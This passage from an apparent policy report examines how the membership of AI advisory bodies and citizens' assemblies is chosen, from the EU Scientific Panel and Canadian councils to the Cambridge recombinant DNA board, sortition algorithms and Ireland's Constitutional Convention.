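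Every EU state has at least one member, as do Iceland and Norway, so meeting the country quotas took 29 seats. A quota seat can still go to a strong candidate, as with the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is the only Irish member. Zenner also got some of the specialists he wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for deception. To measure how the quotas affected the quality of appointments, researchers would need to compare the members with the applicants whom the Commission turned down.

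Quotas may also bring benefits to which Zenner gives little weight. The panel can help national authorities enforce the Act, and an expert from a small country may know its language, companies and officials. Governments may also more readily accept criticism of a popular AI model from a panel with a member from their own country. Neither benefit requires every member to be a specialist in the most capable models, but the panel needs enough specialists to do its technical work.

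The EU is stricter than the UN about industry ties. EU experts may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The four UN panel members from technology companies would probably all be ineligible under this rule. EU experts must also declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations with their CVs.

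Zenner would have accepted more ties, including research grants and contracts to test models, as long as enough members had none and the group as a whole was impartial. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* cites research comparing large technology companies' effect on academic integrity with the tobacco industry's. Pham-Kanter found that bias among FDA advisers was clearest in those tied to a single company, which gives some support to a middle position. But AI companies may share an interest in lighter regulation even when they compete for customers, so ties to several of them may not cancel out.

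The EU's rule doesn't exclude former employees, such as Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now sits on the panel. Former employees can explain how a company works without depending on it for income, but they may still have friends there or hold a grudge. The rule doesn't mention shares either, although experts must declare any interest that might compromise their independence.

The panel's composition could affect what the AI Office investigates. A simple majority of members can issue a "qualified alert" to the Office about a risk from a general-purpose model. A member working on a particular task can also ask the Office to demand information from a company if at least a third of the panel (20 of the 60 members) supports the request, though the Office can refuse. The 11 members from outside the 30 countries could not reach a third by themselves, but 20 members with a shared concern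 could start the process without majority support.

The regulation gives specific grounds for dismissing experts, including loss of independence and breach of confidentiality. This protects them more than letting the Commission remove them at will, but the Commission can still decline to renew their terms after two years.

### A larger forum for interested parties

The Advisory Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applications across industry, civil society and academia, according to the European Commission. Its permanent members include the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three European standards organisations. Members elect their co-chairs and can serve at most two terms of two years.

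The forum lets companies take part without presenting their representatives as neutral experts, much like the American distinction between independent advisers and representatives. It can include far more interests than the panel, but 174 members can hardly discuss a difficult question together, so subgroups will probably do much of the work. The people who choose the subgroups' members and write their papers may then influence the advice more than the balance of the whole forum does.

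Both EU bodies are too new for anyone to tell whether their membership has affected their advice. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss, among other things, incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The meeting shows that the Commission can assemble the experts quickly when something goes wrong, but it does not show whether a panel chosen without quotas would have given different advice.

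### Canada's separate councils

Canada has separate AI advisory councils for national strategy, labour and culture. Prime Minister Mark Carney's 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence advises on the strategy his government released in June 2026. According to BetaKit, its members include Bengio and several other AI researchers, technology investors and founders, the head of a pension fund manager, a former bank executive and a former national security adviser. None of the jobs listed is in a trade union or the arts.

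The government describes the council's advice as independent, but some members are close to the government or its strategy. Patrick Pichette runs a new federal agency for digital transformation, and Thomas Pitfield is a senator. Pichette and another member, the economist and investor Ajay Agrawal, served on the task force that advised on the strategy. They know why the government made its choices, which should make their advice more usable, but they may find it harder to tell the government those choices were wrong.

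A separate labour council lets workers' representatives set the agenda, instead of giving them one or two votes among 13. Its members can spend a whole meeting on how AI monitors warehouse staff, for example, which a strategy council might cover in ten minutes. A culture council can give the same attention to whether AI companies should pay artists for training data. Each council can also publish a clear position that its members would otherwise have to weaken to agree on a joint report.

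But separate councils can leave the hardest disagreements unresolved. Suppose the government is considering subsidising AI tools that automate call centres. The strategy council might recommend the subsidy because companies would become more productive, and the labour council might oppose it because people would lose their jobs. If the councils never meet, neither has to answer the other's evidence or propose a compromise. Separate councils therefore lose the benefit that rebuttal has in Krishna and Morgan's model, unless the government arranges joint hearings.

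The government would also find it easier to choose the advice it likes. It could call the strategy council's view "the expert advice" and the labour council's view "stakeholder feedback", even if both rested on good evidence. This would be harder if the government had to explain publicly why it followed one council over another. The arrangement is too recent to show how the government will handle such conflicts.

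Bengio sits on the UN panel, the EU's Scientific Panel and the Canadian council. He is among the most accomplished people in the field, so each appointment is easy to defend. But because the three bodies share a member, agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three groups with no members or sources in common. An appointer looking at only one body would not notice this.

Estonia's AI council initially had only men, a simpler example of an appointer missing an imbalance. This was visible from a list of names, and adding women could correct it. Officials would find it harder to notice that every member had trained in the same field or depended on the same investors. The UN panel has 19 women and 21 men, yet its critics worry about shared research interests.

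### The United States moves towards executives

In April 2022, the Commerce Department appointed the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee, all nominated by the public, to advise the president and the federal office that coordinates AI policy. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists 12 members who worked at companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic, and one who led a software trade association. Seven others worked at universities, six at non-profit organisations and one at the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions.

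Public nomination widened the pool of candidates but produced a committee with few public representatives. The department still chose the members, and people whose employers have a public affairs office may be best placed to win a nomination. The mixed membership did give a union official and several academics a chance to challenge company executives directly, which separate councils would not.

The first members' three-year terms ended in 2025, and it is unclear whether the committee still has any real influence on policy. Congress required the committee to be set up, but such a law cannot ensure that an administration fills every seat promptly or reads the advice.

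President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in January 2025, with room for 24 members. Those he named in March 2026 were nearly all technology executives, founders and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Larry Ellison of Oracle. They know far more than most academics about what it costs to build data centres and what customers want. But they also stand to gain or lose a lot from decisions about chips, energy and regulation, like the biased advisers that Crawford and Sobel modelled.

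Comparing the council with the earlier committee cannot by itself show the effect of composition, because the two bodies served different presidents, had different remits and advised on different generations of AI. A president who wanted faster development might also have appointed executives because they agreed with him, in which case their advice would reflect his policy as much as shape it.

### A company's board

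Companies can dissolve their advisory bodies even more easily than governments can. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then ended it about a week later after employees protested against one of its members. Meta, then called Facebook, tried to make its Oversight Board harder to remove by funding it through a separate trust, initially with $130 million.

The Oversight Board's first 20 members were announced in May 2020. Facebook chose the four co-chairs and then chose the other 16 members jointly with them. The board now leads the search for new members. Meta and the public can suggest candidates, and the trustees make the formal appointments. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision that Meta dislikes. Facebook also chose the first trustees, so the company still has some influence, though it is now less direct and takes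 longer to have an effect.

Critics questioned the membership of Meta's Oversight Board from the start. Five of the first 20 members came from the United States and only one from India, which had more Facebook users than any other country. Most were lawyers, academics, journalists or former politicians. In 2020, a group of academics and campaigners set up a rival "Real Facebook Oversight Board", arguing that the official one had too little power. The official board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. In 2025, after Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and ended its American fact-checking programme, the official board criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily.

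The board has also shown some independence. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump's account but ruled that the company could not leave the suspension indefinite, and gave it six months to choose a proper penalty. A board that wanted to please Facebook could have approved the whole decision, or chosen the penalty itself so that the company didn't have to. But one ruling is not enough to tell whether the members' backgrounds mattered, since a different group of lawyers might have objected to the vague penalty for the same reason.

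The board has decided enough cases for researchers to study how members' backgrounds relate to their votes. Five-member panels normally hear the cases, but the board doesn't reveal who sat on each panel. This protects members from threats and government pressure, a serious concern when a case involves an armed conflict or a head of state. It also prevents outsiders from testing whether, for example, American members give more weight to free speech. An AI body could allow such research and still protect members to some extent by releasing individual votes after several years, or by sharing the votes with independent researchers who agree to keep names confidential.

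## Can members without technical training give sound advice?

Officials have rarely asked a mostly lay group to judge a dispute between scientists. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so in 1976, after Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one organism into another. Some biologists feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease, while others thought the danger remote. More recently, organisers in Belgium and Switzerland have chosen citizens by lottery to discuss AI, and AI companies have consulted thousands of people online.

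### The Cambridge board

In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, published safety guidelines that ranked laboratories from P1 (the least physical containment) to P4 (the most). Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory. After two crowded hearings, the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also decided to set up a review board.

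The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members and explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had suggested combining supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists and geneticists. The issue had reached the council because scientists disagreed, and Sullivan doubted that he could find knowledgeable scientists without preconceived views. He therefore appointed residents from different walks of life and different parts of the city. The board could still hear the opposing scientists testify and rebut each other, without giving either side a vote.

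The nine members were less ordinary than the phrase "citizens' board" suggests. They included two physicians (one a specialist in infectious diseases), a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and another former councillor. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes another member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group critical of the research. Cambridge Day (2026) also mentions a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, and reports that nobody on the board had experience of biological research. The case is therefore better evidence of what capable people can do outside their own field than of what a cross-section of the public can do.

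*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony over more than four months. Witnesses included NIH officials, well-known advocates of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. The board could also request reports from the universities' safety committees, examine laboratory designs and, with Sullivan's approval, hire scientific consultants. It worked like a court, and Scheffler describes its standard as proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The first chairman, also the city's health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

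The members recommended that P3 research go ahead under stricter conditions than the NIH required. The most important was that every P3 experiment meet a standard called EK2, which required a host, such as a weakened strain of *E. coli* bacteria, that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who had become chairman, said this idea came from a University of Michigan study. So the members had to recognise that a technical safeguard experts had already proposed was worth the burden, rather than invent one themselves.

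On 7 February 1977 the council voted 9–0 to make the board's proposals law. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, filed an affidavit explaining that he voted for them only because his attempt to ban the research completely had failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required institutions to write safety manuals, train staff, test altered organisms for resistance to common drugs, try to detect any that had survived in laboratory workers, and report unusual illnesses. Each university's safety committee needed a community representative with no other tie to the university, and a new city committee would review all proposed experiments. The ordinance banned any experiment that needed more containment than P3 and EK2, and the city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

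The board also wanted the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and keep a register of people who worked in these laboratories, neither of which a city could do.

### Was the board's advice sound?

Scientists on both sides praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, told Dalton that the members had educated themselves successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, but thought the EK2 requirement was excessive for P3 laboratories. Hayes replied that the NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and that the precaution would be only a small burden on researchers. Meselson probably knew more about the bacteria, but Hayes made a reasonable argument about how rules change.

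Other scientists thought the city's rules were a greater burden. Scheffler quotes a letter in which David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the NIH allowed research he wanted to do but Cambridge did not. The city's new health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, conceded that many local biologists felt severely handicapped. But he thought that if they lacked organisms safe enough for their experiments, they had a reason to create some.

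Park and Thacher, writing in the magazine of Science for the People, agreed that the board had shown non-experts could judge experts, but criticised it for neglecting who would profit from genetic engineering and what the research might do to ecosystems. Sullivan had limited the board to public health in Cambridge, so these omissions reflect its remit more than its members' abilities.

Fifty years later, nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research, according to Cambridge Day. Some of the extra rules may therefore have been unnecessary, although the members could not have known that in 1976. A board that required proof beyond reasonable doubt was bound to be too cautious more often than too permissive. The board's main conclusion, that the city should allow the research under supervision, has held up much better than the mayor's proposed ban would have.

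The rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the ordinance unexpectedly helped keep the industry in the city. According to Scheffler, the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the political fight there was over, while neighbouring cities might still impose new rules. But Biogen's advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, so the company might have come anyway.

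Two features of the Cambridge case would be hard to reproduce for frontier AI. Sullivan wanted an independent board, but another official with the same power could have filled it with allies. Well-qualified opponents of the research also worked nearby and could explain what was wrong with the assurances from Harvard and the NIH. If everyone who has examined an unreleased AI model works for its developer, a lay board would have no independent expert to challenge the developer's assurances. Outside testers would need access to the model before the board could hear an informed dispute about it.

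### How selection by lot works

Sullivan picked each Cambridge member himself. The organisers of a citizens' assembly use a lottery instead. Most people decline to take part, so the organisers usually invite thousands at random, and a computer program then draws the members from those who agree.

Few of the people invited to the recent assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland offered to take part. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. About 10% of the people contacted (734) answered a questionnaire, and 177, or 2.5% of those invited, said they were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these 177.

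The first stage differs between countries. French organisers have dialled random telephone numbers. In Germany, municipalities hold the population registers, so organisers have to choose which towns to contact. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proposes algorithms for this choice and a rule that, among the towns contacted, larger ones should receive at least as many letters as smaller ones.

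Volunteers differ from the population, and organisers correct for this with quotas. In a pool of 100 volunteers, for example, 75 might have a university degree, although only half the population does. To match the population, an assembly of 20 would need ten graduates and ten non-graduates. Each graduate would then have a 13% chance of selection (10 out of 75) and each non-graduate a 40% chance (10 out of 25), and no algorithm can close this gap while respecting the quota. Without the quota, everyone would have a 20% chance, but the assembly would probably have about 15 graduates.

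When organisers set quotas on several traits at once, the selection program can create further, avoidable gaps between volunteers' chances of being chosen. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that older programs added members one at a time, choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This method usually produced an assembly that met the quotas, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of selection.

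A much smaller case shows how the choice of method matters. Ten people volunteer for a two-person panel, which must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are one graduate woman, one non-graduate man, four non-graduate women and four graduate men. The graduate woman can serve only with the non-graduate man. Any of the non-graduate women can serve with any of the graduate men, which gives 16 more valid pairs.

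| How the program draws the pair | Chance for the graduate woman and the non-graduate man | Chance for each of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 valid pairs equally likely | 6% | 24% |
| Everyone assigned to one of five fixed pairs, all equally likely | 20% | 20% |
| The rare pair one time in five, otherwise any of the other 16 | 20% | 20% |

Flanigan and colleagues choose the probabilities of whole panels so that people's chances of being selected are as equal as possible. Their program starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest way to divide the probability among them. It then adds whichever valid panel would improve fairness most, and repeats these steps until no new panel helps. It draws one panel at random using those probabilities. The version they released, called LEXIMIN, first makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so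 on.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with an older selection program, LEGACY, using data from ten real assemblies. In nine of them, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected. The largest assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. LEGACY gave some of them a chance of 0.03% or less, whereas LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. In the median assembly, LEGACY gave 46% of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone. By June 2021, one British organisation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

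### The biases that remain

LEXIMIN can give people equal chances using very few panels, like the five fixed pairs in the table, where each non-graduate woman can serve with only one of the four graduate men. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) developed two programs that spread the probability over as many panels as possible. One corresponds to the first row of the table. The other also keeps individual chances fair and corresponds to the third row. In tests on real data, the programs' panels tended to include more varied combinations of traits than LEXIMIN-style panels.

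Quotas on single traits do not ensure that combinations of traits are represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that an assembly can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but hardly any young women. Organisers could set a quota for every combination, but six or seven traits would soon produce more combinations than there are seats.

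Volunteers can also lie to improve their chance of selection. In the earlier example, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises their chance from 13% to about 38%. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), LEXIMIN is vulnerable to such lies because it raises low chances without limiting high ones. A rule that only limits high chances often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Organisers can check a person's age much more easily than their political views.

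A bigger problem is that no program can select people who did not volunteer. The Swiss data show part of the resulting bias. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but the draw reduced their share of the assembly to 37.5%. People on the political right made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the members who stated a position. The EPFL AI Center also noted that members voted regularly, and suggested that the technical subject may have discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI from replying.

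The organisers had asked everyone who replied how they felt about AI, but they balanced the draw on other traits. They could easily have added a quota on attitudes to AI, though it would not have brought in the 6,266 people who never replied, some of whom may avoid AI or distrust institutions that write to them about it.

### Two assemblies on AI

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI over three weekends in 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU governments. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew 60 people, who first met in February, according to Agence Europe (2024). The Foreign Ministry organised the panel and chose its subject, and a consultancy, Missions Publiques, helped to run it. The consultancy's work included coordinating and briefing the experts, according to its *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The government and its contractor therefore had a good deal of control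 over what members heard.

The panel was asked for a vision of desirable and undesirable AI, and it produced nine key messages rather than a list of recommendations. The first was that AI should assist people at work without replacing them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). Few politicians would disagree, but the message gives them little guidance when a company can replace half its call centre staff with AI. The panel was more useful in showing what officials had overlooked. Press Club Brussels reported that members cared about AI's environmental effects and about deepfakes, which they thought EU policy did not cover sufficiently.

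The panel presented its results to politicians and companies on 25 May 2024, four days after EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval. That was too late to change the law's text, though members could still influence how officials applied it.

The Swiss assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. It was a joint project of the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The Swiss association Demoscan designed and ran the discussions. Members narrowed eight groups of issues to five and agreed on 20 proposals, half aimed at politicians and half at society at large.

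Some of these proposals were concrete. Members wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI users and providers, a label for human-made work, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. Others, such as adopting "protective measures" for workers, were so vague that almost any government action would satisfy them. Even the tax would need much more work, because officials would have to decide how to prove that AI caused a job loss and whether the developer or the employer using the system should pay.

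None of the assembly's proposals set conditions for developing or releasing the most capable models, although 63% of respondents to the earlier questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The assembly's opening statement called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously, but no proposal explained how to impose them. Members may have preferred to address problems that Switzerland could solve alone.

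No government commissioned the Swiss assembly. The EPFL AI Center's final report, published in February 2026, offers the proposals as a basis for further work and mentions no official promise to respond. The Cambridge council, by contrast, had asked about a particular kind of research and paused that research while waiting for an answer. It made the board's advice law within seven weeks of receiving it. Both AI assemblies had a broad theme and no pending decision, which probably explains their vague advice better than the members' lack of training does.

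### Company consultations

AI companies have consulted far more people than these assemblies did, but they used different methods and kept control of the results. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. Participants voted online on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a "constitution", then trained a model to judge and revise its answers by those principles.

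The researchers compared this model with one trained on principles Anthropic wrote itself. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore treats the result as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. She campaigns for citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme.

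The experiment shows only that researchers can turn lay preferences into a working model without an obvious loss of performance. The two sets of principles it compared differed in wording and emphasis as well as in origin, so a company team might have achieved the same improvement by adding a few sentences about fairness. The experiment also did not test whether deliberation helps, because participants did not hear witnesses or discuss the statements with each other.

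Anthropic did not make the method permanent. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the constitution the company published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 people in a week, but only people who already used its product.

Landemore complains that OpenAI's grant programme never came close to the scale its user base would allow. Meta came closer to an assembly. In 2022, with Stanford University and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, it held online discussions about bullying in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It held two more forums, in 2023 and 2024, on generative AI. Each had more than 1,000 participants and covered subjects such as what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data.

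Unlike participants in Anthropic's experiment, those in Meta's forums talked to each other, in small groups. But Meta chose the questions and could ignore the answers. A government may also be free to ignore a citizens' assembly, but the assembly's members usually write their own recommendations and publish them together, so everyone can see which ones the government rejects.

### Do briefings steer members?

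People who know little about a subject depend on whoever explains it to them. Critics of citizens' assemblies therefore argue that organisers can get the answer they want by choosing the experts and the briefing papers.

The Swiss assembly gives some reason for concern. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL centre that organised the event, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. His introduction covered the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and Swiss and open AI models. The other named speakers were two members of parliament and an expert from CH++, a Swiss organisation that promotes technological expertise. By the end, members viewed AI more favourably on average, a statistically significant change. They recommended long-term public funding for AI research, and their examples included EPFL and Apertus, an open Swiss model that EPFL had helped to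 develop.

This pattern is consistent with steering, but also with ordinary learning. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the questionnaire, so many members might have wanted to fund them anyway. Members also asked for new taxes, audits and stronger copyright, which suggests that the AI centre had not won them over completely. There was no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change in attitude came from the talks, from discussion, or from news about AI during those two weeks.

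Members rated the organisers' neutrality very highly, giving EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11. This suggests that nobody felt pushed, but members could judge only what they heard. People new to the subject may not notice when an accurate briefing leaves out an important risk. The listed topics of the main talks did not include losing control of advanced AI, which may be another reason why the proposals largely omitted it.

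Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury on the future of a road through a rainforest, and reported in 2003 that jurors' views changed more while they were gathering information than during the formal discussion that followed. If that is typical, the choice of witnesses may matter more than the quality of the debate. But this was a single small jury, and the jurors were probably already deliberating, alone and with each other, while they gathered information.

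A later experiment near New Haven, Connecticut, isolated the effect of discussion. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues gave all participants the same briefing and randomly assigned half to discuss airport expansion first and half to discuss the sharing of tax revenue between towns first. After the first discussion, the researchers could compare people who had discussed an issue with people who had only been briefed on it. Discussion changed views on tax sharing, which few people had thought about, but had little effect on views about the airport, already a well-known local controversy. Many questions about frontier AI are similarly unfamiliar, so members may be unusually open to both good arguments and biased ones.

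The Cambridge board disagreed with some of the most prestigious witnesses it heard. Supporters of the research had the more polished case, according to Cambridge Day, and the board accepted its main conclusion but rejected the assurance that the NIH guidelines were enough. Its members had months to question people on both sides, including technicians who knew the daily work of laboratories, while the Swiss members had four days and spent much of that time writing.

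An AI assembly could copy some of these conditions. Opposing experts could agree on a briefing and mark the points they still dispute, and members could call their own witnesses after the first weekend. Lay members would still find it hard to check a safety test themselves, but they could ask who ran it, what it left out, and whether an independent expert had repeated it.

Organisers could also measure steering at little extra cost. The Swiss assembly chose its members from volunteers by lottery, which left 137 without a seat. If the organisers had surveyed those 137 again in November and adjusted for each person's chance of selection, they could have separated the assembly's effect on opinion from the effect of the news. If they had also sent half of them the briefing on its own, they could have estimated how much of the change came from the briefing and how much from the rest of the process.

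## What happens when different kinds of members sit together?

The Cambridge board and the Swiss assembly heard specialists as witnesses and left the recommendations to lay members. Other bodies seat different kinds of people together as members, usually because their founders want one group to supply what the other lacks. For example, politicians can carry a proposal into law, and ministers can appoint people with skills that voters overlooked. But the better informed or more confident group may write the recommendations in everyone's name.

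### Citizens and politicians in Ireland

In the 2000s, citizens' assemblies with no politicians as members proposed new electoral systems in British Columbia and Ontario. The main parties stayed silent during the referendum campaigns, and neither province changed its system. *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) argues that Ireland's Constitutional Convention reduced this risk by including politicians.

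The Convention had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, Tom Arnold, who had run a charity. A market research company chose the citizens at random to resemble the population, while the parties picked their own politicians. Between December 2012 and February 2014, members considered ten topics, eight of which the government had set. They spent a single weekend on each topic but one, according to a note on the Convention from its successor, the Citizens' Assembly (2017). Members talked in groups of seven or eight with a trained facilitator, and changed tables between meetings. They voted by secret ballot, so parties could not force their politicians to vote together.

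Farrell, the Convention's former research director, and his colleagues looked for signs that politicians had dominated the discussions. They surveyed members at the end of most weekends, and 14% of citizens' responses and 9% of politicians' agreed that some participants had dominated. Agreement among all members reached 20% in the weekend on parliamentary reform, a subject politicians knew well.

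Note-takers also ticked off each contribution at the tables, and counted 560 from citizens and 356 from politicians. Politicians held a third of the seats and made 39% of the contributions. That 39% is the raw share, although Farrell and colleagues present it as adjusted for the size of each group. Adjusted for group size, the average politician spoke about 27% more often than the average citizen. This gap is modest, but the count does not show who used most of the time, because a tick could stand for a long speech or a brief "I agree".

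Domination seemed to be more of a problem in a 2015 British experiment, where citizens in an assembly that included politicians were more likely to report it than citizens in one without them. The British assemblies met for only two weekends, so members had less time to get used to each other than members in Ireland did.

The politicians' own views could also have influenced the Convention. Farrell and colleagues used a survey of candidates in the 2011 election to place politicians on a scale where higher scores were more conservative. The 13 Convention members in the survey averaged 4.23, compared with 5.03 for elected politicians outside the Convention. The researchers concluded that the members were slightly more liberal, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). It was also much smaller than the gap between the two governing parties, Fine Gael and Labour, whose candidates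 averaged 8.17 and 1.96. When the researchers looked at which politicians attended, including substitutes, the evidence of a liberal lean was stronger (p = 0.058).

### Did the politicians change the Convention's advice?

Farrell and colleagues saw the clearest sign of influence on electoral reform, where the politicians' own careers were at stake. Before the debate, four of the seven politicians who answered the survey opposed changing the system, compared with seven of the 24 citizens. Among the 31 members who answered both before and after, support for reform fell from 20 to 17, as five supporters turned against it and two opponents came to favour it. The researchers write that opinion shifted from favouring reform to opposing it, but by their own figures most of these members still favoured it.

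The official ballot fits those figures, with 54% voting for change. But members rejected one alternative, a system that combines local seats with party lists, by 79% to 20%. If politicians cast a third of the votes, at least two-thirds of the citizens must have opposed it too. The politicians therefore could not have outvoted the citizens, though they may have persuaded some of them.

Politicians' votes may have mattered more on lowering the voting age, which passed by only 52% to 47%. Beforehand, 12 of 17 politicians supported the idea, compared with half of the 38 citizens who answered. If all the politicians present voted in that proportion, only about 43% of citizens voted in favour. Nobody can check this, because the organisers counted everyone's ballots together and later destroyed them.

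### What happened to the Irish recommendations

The Convention made 38 recommendations, 18 of which required changes to the constitution. The size of the majority in the Convention poorly predicted what happened next.

| Proposal | Convention vote | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% to 19% | Voters approved it in May 2015 |
| Let younger people stand for president | 50% to 47% | Voters rejected it in May 2015 |
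| Lower the voting age | 52% to 47% | The government promised a referendum but had not held one by July 2018 |
| Stop treating blasphemy as an offence in the constitution | 61% to 38% | Voters approved removal in October 2018 |
| Change the clause on women's role in the home | 88% to 11% | Voters rejected a replacement in March 2024 |
| Elect the speaker of parliament by secret ballot | 88% to 12% | Parliament adopted it |
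| Strengthen economic, social and cultural rights | 85% to 15% | The government rejected it |

The 2024 defeat is poor evidence about the Convention, because a later assembly without politicians had reconsidered the clause. DemocracyNext's *What just happened in Ireland* also points out that the government put much weaker wording to voters than that assembly had recommended.

In *What happens after a citizens assembly* (politicalreform.ie, 2018), Farrell found at least some progress on eight of the ten topics by July 2018, counting those on which the government had only promised a referendum. He conceded that the government had done some cherry-picking.

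It is unclear how much the politicians' presence helped. The successor assembly of 2016–2018 had 99 citizens and no politicians, but its recommendation to remove the constitutional ban on abortion also led to a successful referendum. A reader replying to Farrell's article suggested the Convention merely gave cover for referendums that Labour, the junior coalition partner, already wanted. That could explain the vote on same-sex marriage, which Labour supported, better than the parliamentary reforms, most of which came in 2016 under a different government.

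The topic may matter more than who the members are. Cahillane (2018), in *Delaying Tactics or Useful Deliberative Exercises*, argues that these bodies seem to work best on sensitive issues that politicians would otherwise avoid. Politicians have a reason to want someone else's recommendation on such issues, whether or not they helped write it.

### A randomised test in Finland

The Finnish city of Turku provides better evidence of how politicians affect discussion, because researchers assigned citizens to groups at random. In May 2020, 171 citizens discussed transport in the city centre online. Ten groups contained only citizens, and 11 also included city councillors, usually two per group.

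*Can politicians and citizens deliberate together* (Grönlund, Herne and colleagues, 2022) found that citizens' opinions changed, but that citizens-only groups and groups mixing citizens with councillors did not differ in opinions or in how citizens rated the discussion. In the mixed groups, 77% of citizens said the councillors had helped them understand the topic, according to *The Development of Democratic Attitudes and Civic Virtues in a Deliberative Mini-Public* (Värttö, Jäske and colleagues).

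The Turku result may not apply to bodies with a larger share of politicians. Councillors made up about a fifth of the average mixed group in Turku, while politicians made up a third of the Irish Convention. Most of the Turku councillors were also volunteers with an interest in planning, and they may have been more willing to listen than politicians defending a party's position.

### The Brussels committee on 5G

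In December 2019, the parliament of the Brussels region added mixed committees of residents and members of parliament to its permanent rules. The first committee met between 29 April and 5 June 2021 to consider how to introduce 5G. Officials drew 10,000 residents aged 16 or over from the national register and invited them to sign up. A second draw selected 45 residents, 36 French speakers and nine Dutch speakers, according to *Brussels residents invited to have their say on 5G* (2021), published by CIRB, the region's IT agency. Fifteen members of parliament joined them.

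Under the Brussels rules, the MPs come from the parliamentary committee responsible for the subject. They therefore know the subject well and can work on the recommendations afterwards, but they may already have taken a public position on it.

Citizens and MPs wrote the recommendations together but voted separately. *Fusing representative and deliberative democracy* (Simon and Vrydagh, 2023) attributes this to the Belgian constitution. The citizens' vote was secret and advisory, while the MPs' vote was public and binding. Separate votes show whether the two groups agree, which the Irish method hid. But in public the MPs voted along party lines, and their long arguments about the wording of each recommendation bored the citizens.

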